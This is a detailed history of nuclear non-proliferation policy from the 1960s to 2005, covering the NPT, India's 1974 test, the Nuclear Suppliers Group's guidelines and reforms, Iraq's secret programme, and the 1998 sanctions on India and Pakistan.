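Johnson and Rusk received the report coolly. Rusk called it as explosive as a nuclear weapon, and Johnson told the members to keep it secret. Several of its proposals conflicted with existing policy, above all the plan for a Multilateral Force, a fleet carrying nuclear missiles that NATO allies would own and man together. The force was meant to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own, but the Soviet Union saw it as a step towards a German bomb. In June 1965 Senator Robert Kennedy irritated Johnson by making a similar case for non-proliferation in a speech. Historians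 disagree about how far the report changed policy. The government presented a draft treaty in August, but it left room for a NATO nuclear force, so the Soviet Union rejected it.

### How much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty came first

| Step | Date | Time since China's test |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's first statement | October 16, 1964 | Same day |
| Gilpatric report | January 21, 1965 | 14 weeks |
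| American draft treaty | August 17, 1965 | 10 months |
| Identical American and Soviet drafts | August 24, 1967 | 2 years 10 months |
| Treaty opens for signature | July 1, 1968 | 3 years 8 months |
| Treaty enters into force | March 5, 1970 | 5 years 4 months |

These intervals overstate how much of the treaty was a response to China. Ireland had been proposing such an agreement at the United Nations since 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution containing the central exchange, in which countries with nuclear weapons would not hand them over or share the information needed to make them, and countries without them would not make or acquire them. Harriman raised the subject with Khrushchev in July 1963 but soon played it down, because he expected the Soviet side to bring up American weapons in Europe and the Multilateral Force, a proposed jointly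 owned NATO force. The main obstacle was therefore in place fifteen months before the Chinese test, and it disappeared only when the United States gave up the idea of the joint force in 1966.

China's test made a non-proliferation treaty more urgent for Washington and affected what other countries wanted in return for signing one. Countries without nuclear weapons, notably India, asked for more than a promise that the existing nuclear powers would not share theirs. The final Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a wider bargain than the Irish resolution. Members without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In exchange, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India still refused to sign.

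The Non-Proliferation Treaty also defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which includes the two earlier outsiders, France and China. The drafters thus accepted the tests already carried out and aimed the rules at any country that might test next. They reused the test ban's withdrawal clause almost word for word, adding that a departing country must explain its reasons to the United Nations Security Council. France and China did not join until 1992.

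## India's 1974 nuclear test and the founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India exploded a nuclear device on May 18, 1974, almost six years after it declined to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty did not specify how its members should respond, and the most lasting response came from a few governments that sold nuclear equipment. Within eighteen months, seven of them had secretly agreed on common conditions of sale. One was France, which had also stayed out of the treaty. American officials had recommended talks among the suppliers almost eight weeks before the test.

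### How India made the plutonium

To make a plutonium bomb, a country needs a reactor, which turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant, which separates the plutonium from the used fuel. Canada gave India a research reactor as aid under an agreement of April 1956. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid for the design and manufacture, while India provided the site and labour and promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run, in return for a similar promise. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in 1960 at Trombay, where India also had a reprocessing plant.

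Neither promise came with international inspection. The IAEA did not yet exist in 1956, and the Canadian agreement had only minimal safeguards. India also insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions, according to the National Security Archive. The United States rejected this reading. In the cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, the US diplomat Schneider recalls that Washington told India in 1970 that it would not count explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful research.

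India called the 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and so, in its view, had broken no promise. American officials reviewing policy that summer concluded in the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the NSC Under Secretaries Committee* that countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced no strict legal limit on such explosions. They called the CIRUS reactor an "early aberration" because suppliers had required inspections of nearly everything else they sold to countries without nuclear weapons.

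The American role in the test was embarrassing but unclear. In June 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy". In August, officials were still asking whether India had used American heavy water to make the plutonium for the test, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156*.

### What the supplier rules covered in 1974

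The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to sell nuclear material and equipment only under IAEA inspection, but does not list the items. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*, the Zangger Committee therefore drew up the first list of them, known as a trigger list, and set three conditions for selling anything on it. The buyer had to promise not to use the item in an explosive, accept IAEA inspection of it, and apply the same conditions if it resold the item.

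The committee had two large gaps. Its rules covered materials and equipment but not technology, such as the designs and know-how for plants that enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, because the treaty clause they were based on did not mention technology. France, a major exporter, was also not a member. US officials warned in March 1974 that other suppliers might ignore the committee if they feared that France would sell the same goods without safeguards.

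Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor, the source of India's plutonium, about a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Zangger Committee existed. Even if France had joined and the committee's list had covered technology, India would still have had the reactor and its spent fuel. Those two gaps mattered more for countries that might follow India, especially Pakistan, which was trying to buy a reprocessing plant.

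### The plan that predated the test

In October 1973 President Nixon asked an interagency committee how the United States should work with other suppliers on the risks of spreading nuclear power. The committee's report of March 25, 1974, the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee*, recommended talks with those suppliers on limits for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. The committee worried mainly that many countries would soon have large amounts of plutonium from power reactors. It also saw a commercial advantage, since the proposed rules mostly extended American ones. Common terms would therefore add little burden for American exporters and might keep them from losing sales to less strict competitors.

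In early April the committee's chairman sent Nixon the plan, which had six aims (Rush, in *Memorandum NSC–U/DM–122*). Suppliers would agree on principles for selling enrichment technology, give weight to whether a buyer had joined the treaty, encourage plants owned by several countries, and consider refusing sales where war or political instability made them dangerous. The other two aims concerned physical security and national export controls. Rush suggested consulting West Germany, France, Canada, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, the six countries that met the Americans in London a year later.

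A draft of the presidential decision was apparently also ready before the test. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*, which runs roughly in date order, places *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, with the draft attached, before the telegram that reported India's explosion. Nixon approved the plan sixteen days after the test. The order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 255* (Kissinger), refers to the April report and does not mention India.

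The test did raise the plan's importance. Nixon and Kissinger had been dismissive of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in June a senior State Department official complained that the subject had lost high-level support. On July 12 Kissinger told his staff that he wanted a policy, "sparked by the Indian peaceful explosion", according to the State Department's *Minutes of Secretary of State Kissinger's Analytical Staff Meeting*.

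India's test also changed the plan's contents. In March the officials had imagined several sets of consultations, but by July Kissinger was considering a conference of suppliers. None of the six aims had mentioned "peaceful" explosions, but the proposal the Americans sent out that autumn would have ruled them out for all countries without nuclear weapons. Without the test, Washington would probably still have consulted other suppliers, but it is doubtful that presidents and foreign ministers would have spent months on it.

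### Why Kissinger did not act against India

Canada wanted to punish India, and within two weeks of the test it had suspended all nuclear cooperation and asked other governments to do the same. Japan condemned the test and considered cutting its aid to India, according to the State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group*. The Soviet Union, which had close ties with India, made no public comment, and the United States said only that it opposed the spread of nuclear weapons.

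Kissinger saw little point in confronting India alone. He told his staff that the Soviet Union would easily win support unless Washington and Moscow first agreed to act together, and that he did not want "lectures to the Indians". India also needed little more from abroad. One official pointed out that India would soon have two more Canadian-type reactors in production, a workforce of 10,000 at its nuclear centre, and plutonium it could use without breaking any further promise.

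The staff therefore concentrated on keeping other countries from following India. The summer policy review had warned that a weak American response might lead as many as ten more countries to acquire a nuclear capability or stage "peaceful" explosions. Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, thought delaying this by ten to fifteen years was a realistic goal. Kissinger thought the spread of nuclear weapons was probably inevitable but worth slowing. Above all, he wanted to stop suppliers from competing for customers by offering the least intrusive inspections.

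On August 2, 1974, Kissinger decided to approach the other suppliers, starting with Moscow and Paris. He did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" while countries with more at stake did nothing, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Later that month his advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters. He chose the discreet meeting, which would make consensus easier.

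The dates of the main steps are as follows:

| Step | Date | Time from India's test |
|---|---|---|
| US officials recommend supplier talks | March 25, 1974 | Almost 8 weeks before |
| Canada suspends nuclear cooperation | By May 31, 1974 | Within 13 days |
| US decision memorandum | June 3, 1974 | 16 days |
| Kissinger decides to approach suppliers | August 2, 1974 | 11 weeks |
| First London meeting | April 23, 1975 | 11 months |
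| Suppliers agree on guidelines | November 5, 1975 | 17½ months |
| IAEA publishes the guidelines | February 1978 | About 3 years 9 months |

The suppliers agreed on a common rule much faster than governments had agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was signed three years and eight months after China's test. The suppliers had a plan to start from, only seven governments had to agree, and no parliament had to ratify the result. Even so, almost nine months passed between Kissinger's decision and the first meeting, mainly because France had not agreed to come.

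### Why the suppliers needed France

France was the only major nuclear supplier that had not signed the treaty. It had said it would act as though it had signed, but American officials considered its export policy lax in practice. In October 1974 they had intelligence that France was signing new export contracts, probably with Pakistan and South Korea. If France had stayed outside the group, it could have taken any order the members refused.

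France's absence would also have kept others away. By late December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, but West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, including France. Japan had not replied, and the Americans thought it unlikely to join without France. The Americans were also alarmed by a West German plan to sell Brazil nuclear technology with weak safeguards, which they could not discuss in the group if West Germany stayed out.

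President Ford raised the matter with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in Martinique in December 1974. Giscard said that France's position on the treaty was "not to join it but to follow the rules of it", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He was wary of creating another CoCom, the committee through which Western governments vetted exports to Communist countries, and complained that CoCom had once taken three years to clear a sale of electronics to Poland. Kissinger assured him that the suppliers would agree on safeguards once, and each could then sell as many reactors as it liked without asking a central authority.

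Giscard also thought it important to include India in the arrangement. Kissinger replied that India would accept safeguards under a general rule but not if they applied only to India, and that he worried India might start selling nuclear materials. India did not take part in the London talks, so the founders left out a country that, by Kissinger's account, had shown some willingness to accept a common rule. It is hard to know how serious India was, and admitting it so soon after the test might have looked like a reward.

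French officials also did not want poorer countries to see France joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and they worried that France would look like a renegade if it were isolated in the negotiations. But France had reasons to cooperate. More nuclear powers would have diminished its status, and it bought highly enriched uranium from the United States. Giscard had also become more concerned about proliferation than the Americans realised.

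On April 18, 1975, five days before the first London meeting, Kissinger assured the French ambassador that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be informal and confidential. The first assurance is the origin of the consensus rule, which still lets one government block a change to the guidelines. The Americans had also promised to be sympathetic to three French requests on other matters, including looser controls on selling reactors to the Soviet Union. White House staff believed the French regarded progress on these requests partly as a condition for attending.

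### What the suppliers left out

According to *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council*, the seven governments broadly agreed at their first meeting to keep the Zangger Committee's three conditions and to add physical protection of the exported goods. They disagreed about what to require of countries buying enrichment and reprocessing plants. France refused to make such sales depend on full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material. West Germany generally sided with France, and the others would not accept stricter conditions than France did.

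Canada pressed hardest for full-scope safeguards. France regarded them as a way of imposing the Non-Proliferation Treaty's obligations on countries that had refused to sign it, as France had. In September 1975 French officials called the idea "alien" to their philosophy, according to U.S. Embassy London (1975). They suggested inspecting any material that passed through or came out of an exported plant, and argued that this would be equivalent in practice to full-scope safeguards.

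Under the French rule, a country in India's position could buy an inspected power reactor and go on making plutonium in an older reactor that no inspector visited. The Canadian rule would have required it to open the older reactor to inspectors too before any member could sell it the new one.

The Americans had included full-scope safeguards in their first proposal but did not fight for them. In another memorandum before the September meeting, Elliott and Lodal considered insisting on much stronger rules. They thought that most other suppliers would support some of these rules and that the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany. But its nuclear exports gave it little leverage over either country, it had promised not to isolate France, and the talks might collapse. Kissinger approved their recommendation to keep compromising.

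According to *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023), a summary of a Foreign Office file, British officials hoped in October that France would accept a compromise text and explain its own position in a separate statement, an arrangement they thought Canada would tolerate. The compromise failed, and France agreed only to consider full-scope safeguards in the future. The suppliers also weakened an American proposal to require sellers to help run any enrichment or reprocessing plant they exported, making it a recommendation instead.

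On November 5, 1975, after a fourth meeting in London, the seven governments agreed on the guidelines. Another Foreign Office summary, *Pages 7-14 from FCO 66759* (2023), credits the United States, Britain, Canada and France with concessions. British officials considered France's renewed cooperation a success in itself, but they still wanted a system in which states would voluntarily put all their civil nuclear plants under inspection.

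### What the guidelines required

The non-binding guidelines required the four conditions from the first meeting and added three things that the Zangger Committee's rules lacked:

- **Technology.** The new trigger list covered know-how for enrichment and reprocessing as well as equipment, including what was needed to run a plant of gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. If a buyer built its own copy of an imported plant of this kind, it had to accept inspection of the copy too.
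- **Restraint.** Members would be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and would encourage the seller's involvement or ownership by several countries.
- **Consultation.** Members would discuss sensitive cases with one another, so that a sale did not add to the risk of conflict or instability.

The rule on copies was probably the cleverest part, because a buyer could otherwise import one plant, learn from it, and build a second outside inspection. A working group settled the list in early December 1975. Its members also agreed that no supplier should seek commercial advantage through its right to consent to a buyer's plans, according to *Page 30 from FCO 66759* (2023).

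The requirement for restraint was much weaker, because each government judged for itself what restraint meant. West Germany's agreement with Brazil and France's plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan could go ahead. Elliott and Lodal had warned that this would draw criticism, since news of the talks had led the public to expect a ban.

The South Korean and Pakistani cases turned out differently. South Korea, an American ally, gave up its plan to buy a reprocessing plant, and France cooperated. *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum of the National Security Council*, sent to the White House in January 1976, reported that France had apparently also decided not to export reprocessing technology in future.

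But France was still willing to go ahead with its sale to Pakistan. In March 1976 Kissinger asked the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, to delay it. He pointed out that Pakistan had no economic need for the plant and an obvious reason to match India. Sauvagnargues replied that the sale was consistent with the London principles and that he saw no reason not to sign that week, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*. France thus used the common rules to defend a sale that the United States had hoped they would discourage.

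### National measures

Canada's suspension remained the strongest step any supplier took against India. The United States paused fuel shipments to the power reactors it had helped India build at Tarapur until India gave further assurances that it would not use the fuel in explosives. Myron Kratzer, the American official mainly responsible for that decision, recalled in interviews published by ADST, an oral-history archive of US diplomacy, that India had in effect already made this promise.

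Congress was harder to satisfy. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Domestic Council and National Security Council Staffs* reports that senators asked whether India had used American material in its device and why the government had not responded more strongly. Congress had moved export licensing to a new independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After a long public hearing, the commission approved one shipment of fuel to India, and Kratzer recalled that it refused every later application.

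The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act followed in 1978, almost four years after the test. It required the government to put stronger controls into all new nuclear agreements and to renegotiate the old ones. For example, a country that bought American fuel would need American permission to reprocess it. The act also required full-scope safeguards for American nuclear exports, a condition the London suppliers had failed to agree on.

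The law caused the most friction with America's allies. Dean Rust, who worked on the new agreements, recalled renegotiating with Australia, Japan, Norway and others over several years. Japan, Switzerland and Spain planned to use plutonium from American fuel in their own reactors, and the United States approved most of their requests only after long delays. None of the three had tested a nuclear device, as India had. The United States could put more pressure on them than on India, which depended on it much less.

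### Was the group a cartel?

Developing countries objected early that a few advanced states were using the group to keep nuclear technology for themselves. Rust said the suppliers held the first eighteen months of meetings largely in secret because they feared being called a cartel. The secrecy made the accusation more believable. Two days after the suppliers agreed on the guidelines, a British minister told Parliament that the talks were confidential and gave no details (Hansard's *HC Deb 07 November 1975 vol 899 c370W* (1975)).

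France once suggested a wider meeting of 27 countries. According to Enders (1975), *Memorandum from Thomas O. Enders to the Secretary*, Kissinger replied in June 1975 that this would create complications. The original seven did admit seven more European countries in 1976, including Sweden, Poland and East Germany, but all were industrialised, so the change did little to answer the objection.

The group was not a cartel in the economic sense. Its members did not fix prices or divide up markets, and they continued to compete to sell reactors. If anything, the commercial interest was in keeping sellers with strict safeguards from losing business to sellers without them. This helped American companies, as the officials had noted in March 1974, but it did not make reactors scarce for buyers who accepted inspection.

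The complaint is stronger for enrichment and reprocessing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb, but the suppliers decided, without consulting the buyers, to limit exports of the most valuable part of that technology. A country that had signed the treaty and accepted full inspection could still find that nobody would sell it a reprocessing plant. France, which helped write this rule, had not signed the treaty. The suppliers had a good reason for the restriction, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb.

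In September 1977 the suppliers agreed to send their guidelines to the IAEA, which published them the following February. The State Department had been reluctant to publish them, partly because they did not require full-scope safeguards, but it wanted to counter talk of a secret cartel. By then France was resisting American pressure to add that requirement and had talked of leaving. The suppliers stopped meeting later in 1978.

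### What the guidelines could not stop

George Vest, the State Department official who led much of the negotiation, reported to Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements between sellers and buyers. He also warned that they would not prevent countries from developing nuclear weapons on their own. Vest was right about India, which already had the reactor, reprocessing plant and trained people. The guidelines could not take these away, but they could make it harder for India to expand its programme with foreign help.

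Pakistan got around the rules differently, by using stolen designs and secret purchases. A Pakistani who had worked for a Dutch, German and British enrichment company stole centrifuge designs, and the government began secretly buying parts. The trigger list covered centrifuge technology but not the ordinary industrial goods that a centrifuge plant also needs. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that Pakistan's buyers were seeking inverters, which control the centrifuges' electricity supply. The United States, Britain and others responded with national controls on such dual-use goods.

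Despite Vest's point, the guidelines had some use. Few countries in 1974 could make everything themselves, and American officials thought Pakistan would need about a decade to test a device without outside help. South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant. The ten additional nuclear countries that officials had feared did not appear, but alliances, the treaty and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building weapons, and there is no good way to separate out the suppliers' contribution. The guidelines were most useful against countries that still needed to buy a complete plant, and India had passed that stage well before 1974.

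## How the supplier rules lasted: Iraq in 1991, India in 1998 and the 2008 exemption

The Nuclear Suppliers Group found it harder to keep its rules up to date than to agree on them. The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991, and during that time Pakistan bought equipment that the rules did not cover. Members adopted much stricter conditions in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and kept them when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2008 they exempted India from the strictest condition.

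### Why the group stopped meeting

Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union all wanted further meetings after 1977. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) used British government files to trace the break in meetings to France and the United States.

France still refused to make sales depend on full-scope safeguards, the main question left open in 1975. French officials also expected developing countries to see another meeting as the suppliers ganging up on them. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about stopping reprocessing, and his administration moved that subject to a new international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official responsible for nonproliferation, later told Stewart that this had shelved the question of full-scope safeguards. Nye had also told the British in 1977 that once the suppliers published their guidelines, France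 could say that the group's work was done. After that, only a working group met, in the middle of 1978.

Tadeusz Strulak, a Polish diplomat who attended the meetings of the 1970s and chaired the one in 1992, wrote in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993) that the long break happened because some suppliers' commercial interests made them unwilling to go beyond the 1977 conditions. He did not blame the Cold War, since both Western and Eastern members had tried to revive the group. The two accounts are compatible because France had both a principle to defend and an export industry.

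Governments went on applying the guidelines through their own laws, and twelve more states subscribed to them during the break. Some members also decided on their own to require full-scope safeguards for their exports, starting with Canada in 1976 and ending with Germany in 1990. But Argentina and Brazil, which were outside the NPT, gave lucrative contracts to suppliers that did not require these safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*.

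The break did the most damage to the group's trigger list, because nobody changed it. The Zangger Committee kept meeting and updated its own list several times, and by 1990 that list was considerably more detailed than the group's.

### Parts that were not on the list

The inverters that Pakistan sought for its centrifuges were high-frequency versions of those that drive lifts and other machinery, so no nuclear list covered them. Stewart found that British officials had information as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy some for enrichment.

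In July 1978 a member of Parliament asked the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, whether he had approved a sale to Pakistan by Emerson, an American company with a factory in Swindon. Dell said no, and explained that Emerson would have needed a licence only if the goods were on Britain's control list (Hansard (1978)). That October he wrote to the foreign secretary that he still doubted export controls would work and worried that they would harm ordinary trade. He agreed to them because he saw no other practical way to stop the sale. Britain began requiring export licences for high-frequency inverters on November 9, 1978. By then, according to the same member of Parliament in Hansard (1979), Emerson had shipped a third of the order.

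Britain had no group meeting at which to raise the matter, so it asked other governments one by one. It began with five countries that it believed made suitable inverters, then tried six more that might. It did not approach the Soviet Union, a founding member of the group, because officials feared that Moscow would exploit the matter politically.

The United States sent its own request to twelve governments in November 1978, the first of about 300 such messages over three years, according to the National Security Archive. The replies were polite but mixed. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there. Sweden worried about how to control goods that were not on the common list. In December the CIA warned that Pakistan might still obtain the main parts it lacked for a centrifuge plant.

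Britain took about two years to move from the first information to its own control, and the suppliers did not adopt a common control until 1992. Stewart thinks the group would probably have been a key forum for controlling such goods if it had kept meeting. That would at least have saved time, but West Germany's answer suggests that meetings alone would not have produced a common list quickly, since one reluctant government could have blocked it. Britain did propose common controls on centrifuge components through the Zangger Committee in 1981, but the results were limited because the committee's mandate covers only goods made specially for nuclear use.

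### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards, so on paper inspectors already had access to all its nuclear material. After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq, as a condition of the cease-fire, to declare its unconventional weapons and let inspectors search for them. Davis and Kay both took part in the searches, and Kay led three of the teams. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), they estimated that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and had cost perhaps $5–10 billion since 1981.

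Iraq enriched uranium mainly by a method that the United States had used during the Second World War. A strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, separating the lighter ions, which a bomb needs, from the heavier ones. Outside experts thought the method too inefficient for anyone to choose, so intelligence agencies did not look for it. Iraq began with declassified American data and improved on the method with modern computer controls. The components were ordinary goods that any research laboratory could buy. Iraq ordered rough iron cores for the giant magnets from Europe, with specifications that would not raise suspicion, and finished them at home.

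The Tarmiya plant, north of Baghdad, would have had 70 of these separators. If all had worked as designed, the plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year. Only eight were running when the war began, and Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams, enriched to an average of 4%. Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have brought the whole plant into operation, though they thought its engineers had solved the relevant problems.

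Iraq also had a centrifuge programme, for which it easily acquired special steel, carbon-fibre rotors and precision machines from a wide variety of Western suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries. These goods were already under export controls, but exporting countries were not enforcing those controls. A longer control list would therefore have helped against the purchases for the magnet programme but not against these.

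IAEA inspectors had regularly visited Tuwaitha, the research centre where Iraq developed both methods, but had not noticed the work because they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq declared. The agency had the authority to demand special inspections but had never used it, and no treaty member had asked it to do so in Iraq.

Governments found it easier to agree on a response to Iraq than to India's 1974 test, because Iraq had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty after signing it, while India had never signed and its test broke no rule that every supplier accepted. The IAEA's governing board found Iraq in breach on July 18, 1991, eleven days after Iraq admitted to a large secret enrichment programme, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Iraq had also just lost a war, so the speed of this finding is weak evidence of how governments would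 treat a more powerful country that cheated. Membership had also made Iraq harder to catch, because suppliers and inspectors paid less attention to it than to India and Pakistan, which had refused to sign. Davis and Kay called Iraq the first known case of a treaty member using the treaty as cover for an all-out weapons effort.

### The reforms of 1992 and 1997

| Step | Date | Time from Iraq's admission |
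|---|---|---|
| Suppliers meet in The Hague | March 5–7, 1991 | 4 months before |
| First nuclear inspection under the cease-fire | May 14, 1991 | Almost 8 weeks before |
| Iraq admits to its enrichment programme | July 7, 1991 | – |
| IAEA board finds Iraq in breach | July 18, 1991 | 11 days |
| Suppliers agree on the new rules in Warsaw | April 3, 1992 | 9 months |
| Dual-use rules take effect | January 1, 1993 | 18 months |
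| IAEA board approves the Model Additional Protocol | May 1997 | 5 years 10 months |

The suppliers met again before inspectors had entered Iraq. Concern about Iraq's purchases was already high, but there were other pressures too. A conference of treaty members had discussed tighter supply rules in 1990, and according to Strulak, the suppliers were coming to agree by the end of that year that dual-use goods needed to be controlled. Carlton Thorne, the American who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, said that the problem was not a sudden discovery and that the war gave the initiative the support it needed for an early agreement. India's 1974 test had likewise made an existing American plan more urgent.

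France had also changed its position by March 1991. It was willing to accept full-scope safeguards and was reconsidering its refusal to join the NPT, which it joined in August 1992. Stewart connects the change to the end of the Cold War and to French plans for disarmament initiatives, which would have lacked credibility from a country outside the treaty. Without this shift, the group would probably have added a dual-use list and left the 1975 quarrel unresolved.

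At Warsaw, 27 governments adopted two main rules (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992). The first covered some 65 dual-use items, listed after a year of negotiations. Members would not sell these items for use in nuclear explosives or uninspected nuclear plants, or where the risk of diversion was unacceptable. The second committed members to requiring full-scope safeguards for all significant new nuclear exports to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers.

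The full-scope condition would not have stopped Iraq, which already accepted such inspections. It was aimed at countries such as India and Pakistan, which did not accept them. The discovery that a treaty member had cheated thus helped the suppliers agree on a rule against non-members that they had been unable to settle after India's 1974 test.

The condition had two exceptions. A member could honour contracts signed before the rule, and it could supply goods essential to running existing plants safely. The suppliers needed the exceptions to reach agreement, but both were open to dispute. Stewart notes that by 1994 some members worried that Russia was not keeping its promise, because it was supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant.

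The weakness in inspections took longer to fix. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, describes a five-year review that ended with a new standard agreement between the IAEA and individual countries. A government that signs it must describe its nuclear activities far more fully, and the IAEA may question whether the account is complete and visit more places to check. The agency therefore looks for undeclared activities as well as missing material. Signing is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* counted 148 signatures, with 129 protocols in force, about twenty years after the IAEA approved the model.

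### The tests of May 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan followed on May 28 and 30. Neither country had ever joined the treaty. Other governments had long assumed that both could build a bomb, but the timing of India's tests was a surprise.

On June 6, less than four weeks after the first Indian test, the UN's *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* condemned India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests. The Council demanded that they stop testing and called on them to end their weapons programmes and their production of material for bombs. It urged them to join the NPT without conditions, and recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The resolution only "encourages" all states to prevent exports that could help either programme, and it imposed no sanctions.

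The Glenn Amendment, a 1994 U.S. law, required the president to impose sanctions on any country other than the recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device, and gave him no power to waive them once imposed. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions*, sanctions on India began on May 13 and on Pakistan on May 30. The United States ended most aid, arms sales, and government credit and loan guarantees, and opposed lending by the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

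Other countries acted alongside the United States. Fourteen countries suspended aid programmes, although only Japan's were large. On June 12 the G8 governments agreed to oppose new non-humanitarian loans from the international lenders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group only reaffirmed its existing rules.

### How the sanctions ended

American farmers were the first to oppose the sanctions. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, and without export credit American sellers would have missed Pakistan's mid-July auctions. The Senate skipped its normal committee review and voted 98–0 to exempt food, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*. The exemption became law on July 14, 1998, two months after the sanctions on India began.

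In October Congress let President Clinton waive many of the other penalties for a year. On November 6 he did so, restoring trade finance for both countries and allowing American officials to support IMF and World Bank loans to Pakistan. *Feasible deals with India and Pakistan after the nuclear tests*, a study of the negotiations, found that within six months the United States had in effect suspended the sanctions while it talked to the two governments.

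President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on September 22, 2001, writing that keeping them would not be in the interest of national security (*Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, Federal Register, 2001). The September 11 attacks had happened eleven days earlier, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2003 that four Indian and twenty Pakistani organisations, with their subsidiaries, were still on the American export-control list.

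In June 1998 the US government set out what it wanted from India and Pakistan. Neither has signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests or stopped producing material for weapons. Neither has announced another test, but India declared its own moratorium soon after its tests, so it is hard to credit the sanctions with that.

### What the sanctions cost India and Pakistan

Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, compared money flowing into the two economies before and after the tests. India received about $4.2 billion less from abroad between April and June 1998 than in the same months of 1997, a drop of roughly 1% of its economy. Foreign aid hardly changed, because the sanctions stopped new commitments while old loans continued to pay out over several years. Private investors withdrew or held back. India made up most of the loss by selling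 more than $4 billion of bonds to Indians living abroad, and its foreign reserves had recovered by October.

Pakistan was far more vulnerable than India because it had few reserves and depended on IMF lending, which the sanctions held up. By mid-July its stock market had fallen 34% more than the rest of Asia's. Its shares dropped when news suggested that the sanctions would hurt and rose when the Senate voted for waivers, so investors were reacting to the sanctions.

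These estimates do not isolate the effect of the sanctions. Investors were also leaving Asia because of the financial crisis that had begun in 1997, although the comparison with other Asian markets partly accounts for this. Pakistan also badly damaged its own economy by freezing all foreign-currency bank accounts on the day of its first test, which stopped much of the money that Pakistanis abroad sent home.

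Morrow and Carriere did not try to measure whether the sanctions changed nuclear policy, because the United States eased them too quickly for a fair test. They argued that the law should keep sanctions automatic, since a future government considering a nuclear test would otherwise expect a waiver. The evidence from 1998 suggests that this expectation would be correct, especially for a large buyer of American wheat.

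The suppliers' condition lasted much longer than the sanctions. Nobody had to renew it, and its cost fell on a few nuclear exporters rather than on farmers. It was also hard to remove. Carnegie Endowment (2017), a study of the group, notes that the consensus rule slows every new measure and may also deter attempts to undo old ones. The condition had no named exception for sixteen years, until the United States itself asked for one.

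### The 2005 agreement and the 2008 exemption

On July 18, 2005, Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that their countries would open civil nuclear trade. Washington wanted a closer partnership with India as China grew stronger, and India wanted uranium and reactors. American law and the suppliers' 1992 condition barred this trade because India would not open its weapons sites to inspectors. Bush promised to ask Congress and the other suppliers to make an exception for India.

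In return, India made these promises:

- It would separate its civil nuclear sites from its military ones and put the civil sites under IAEA inspection.
- It would sign an Additional Protocol for the civil sites.
- It would continue its moratorium on nuclear testing.
- It would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.
- It would bring its export controls into line with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime.
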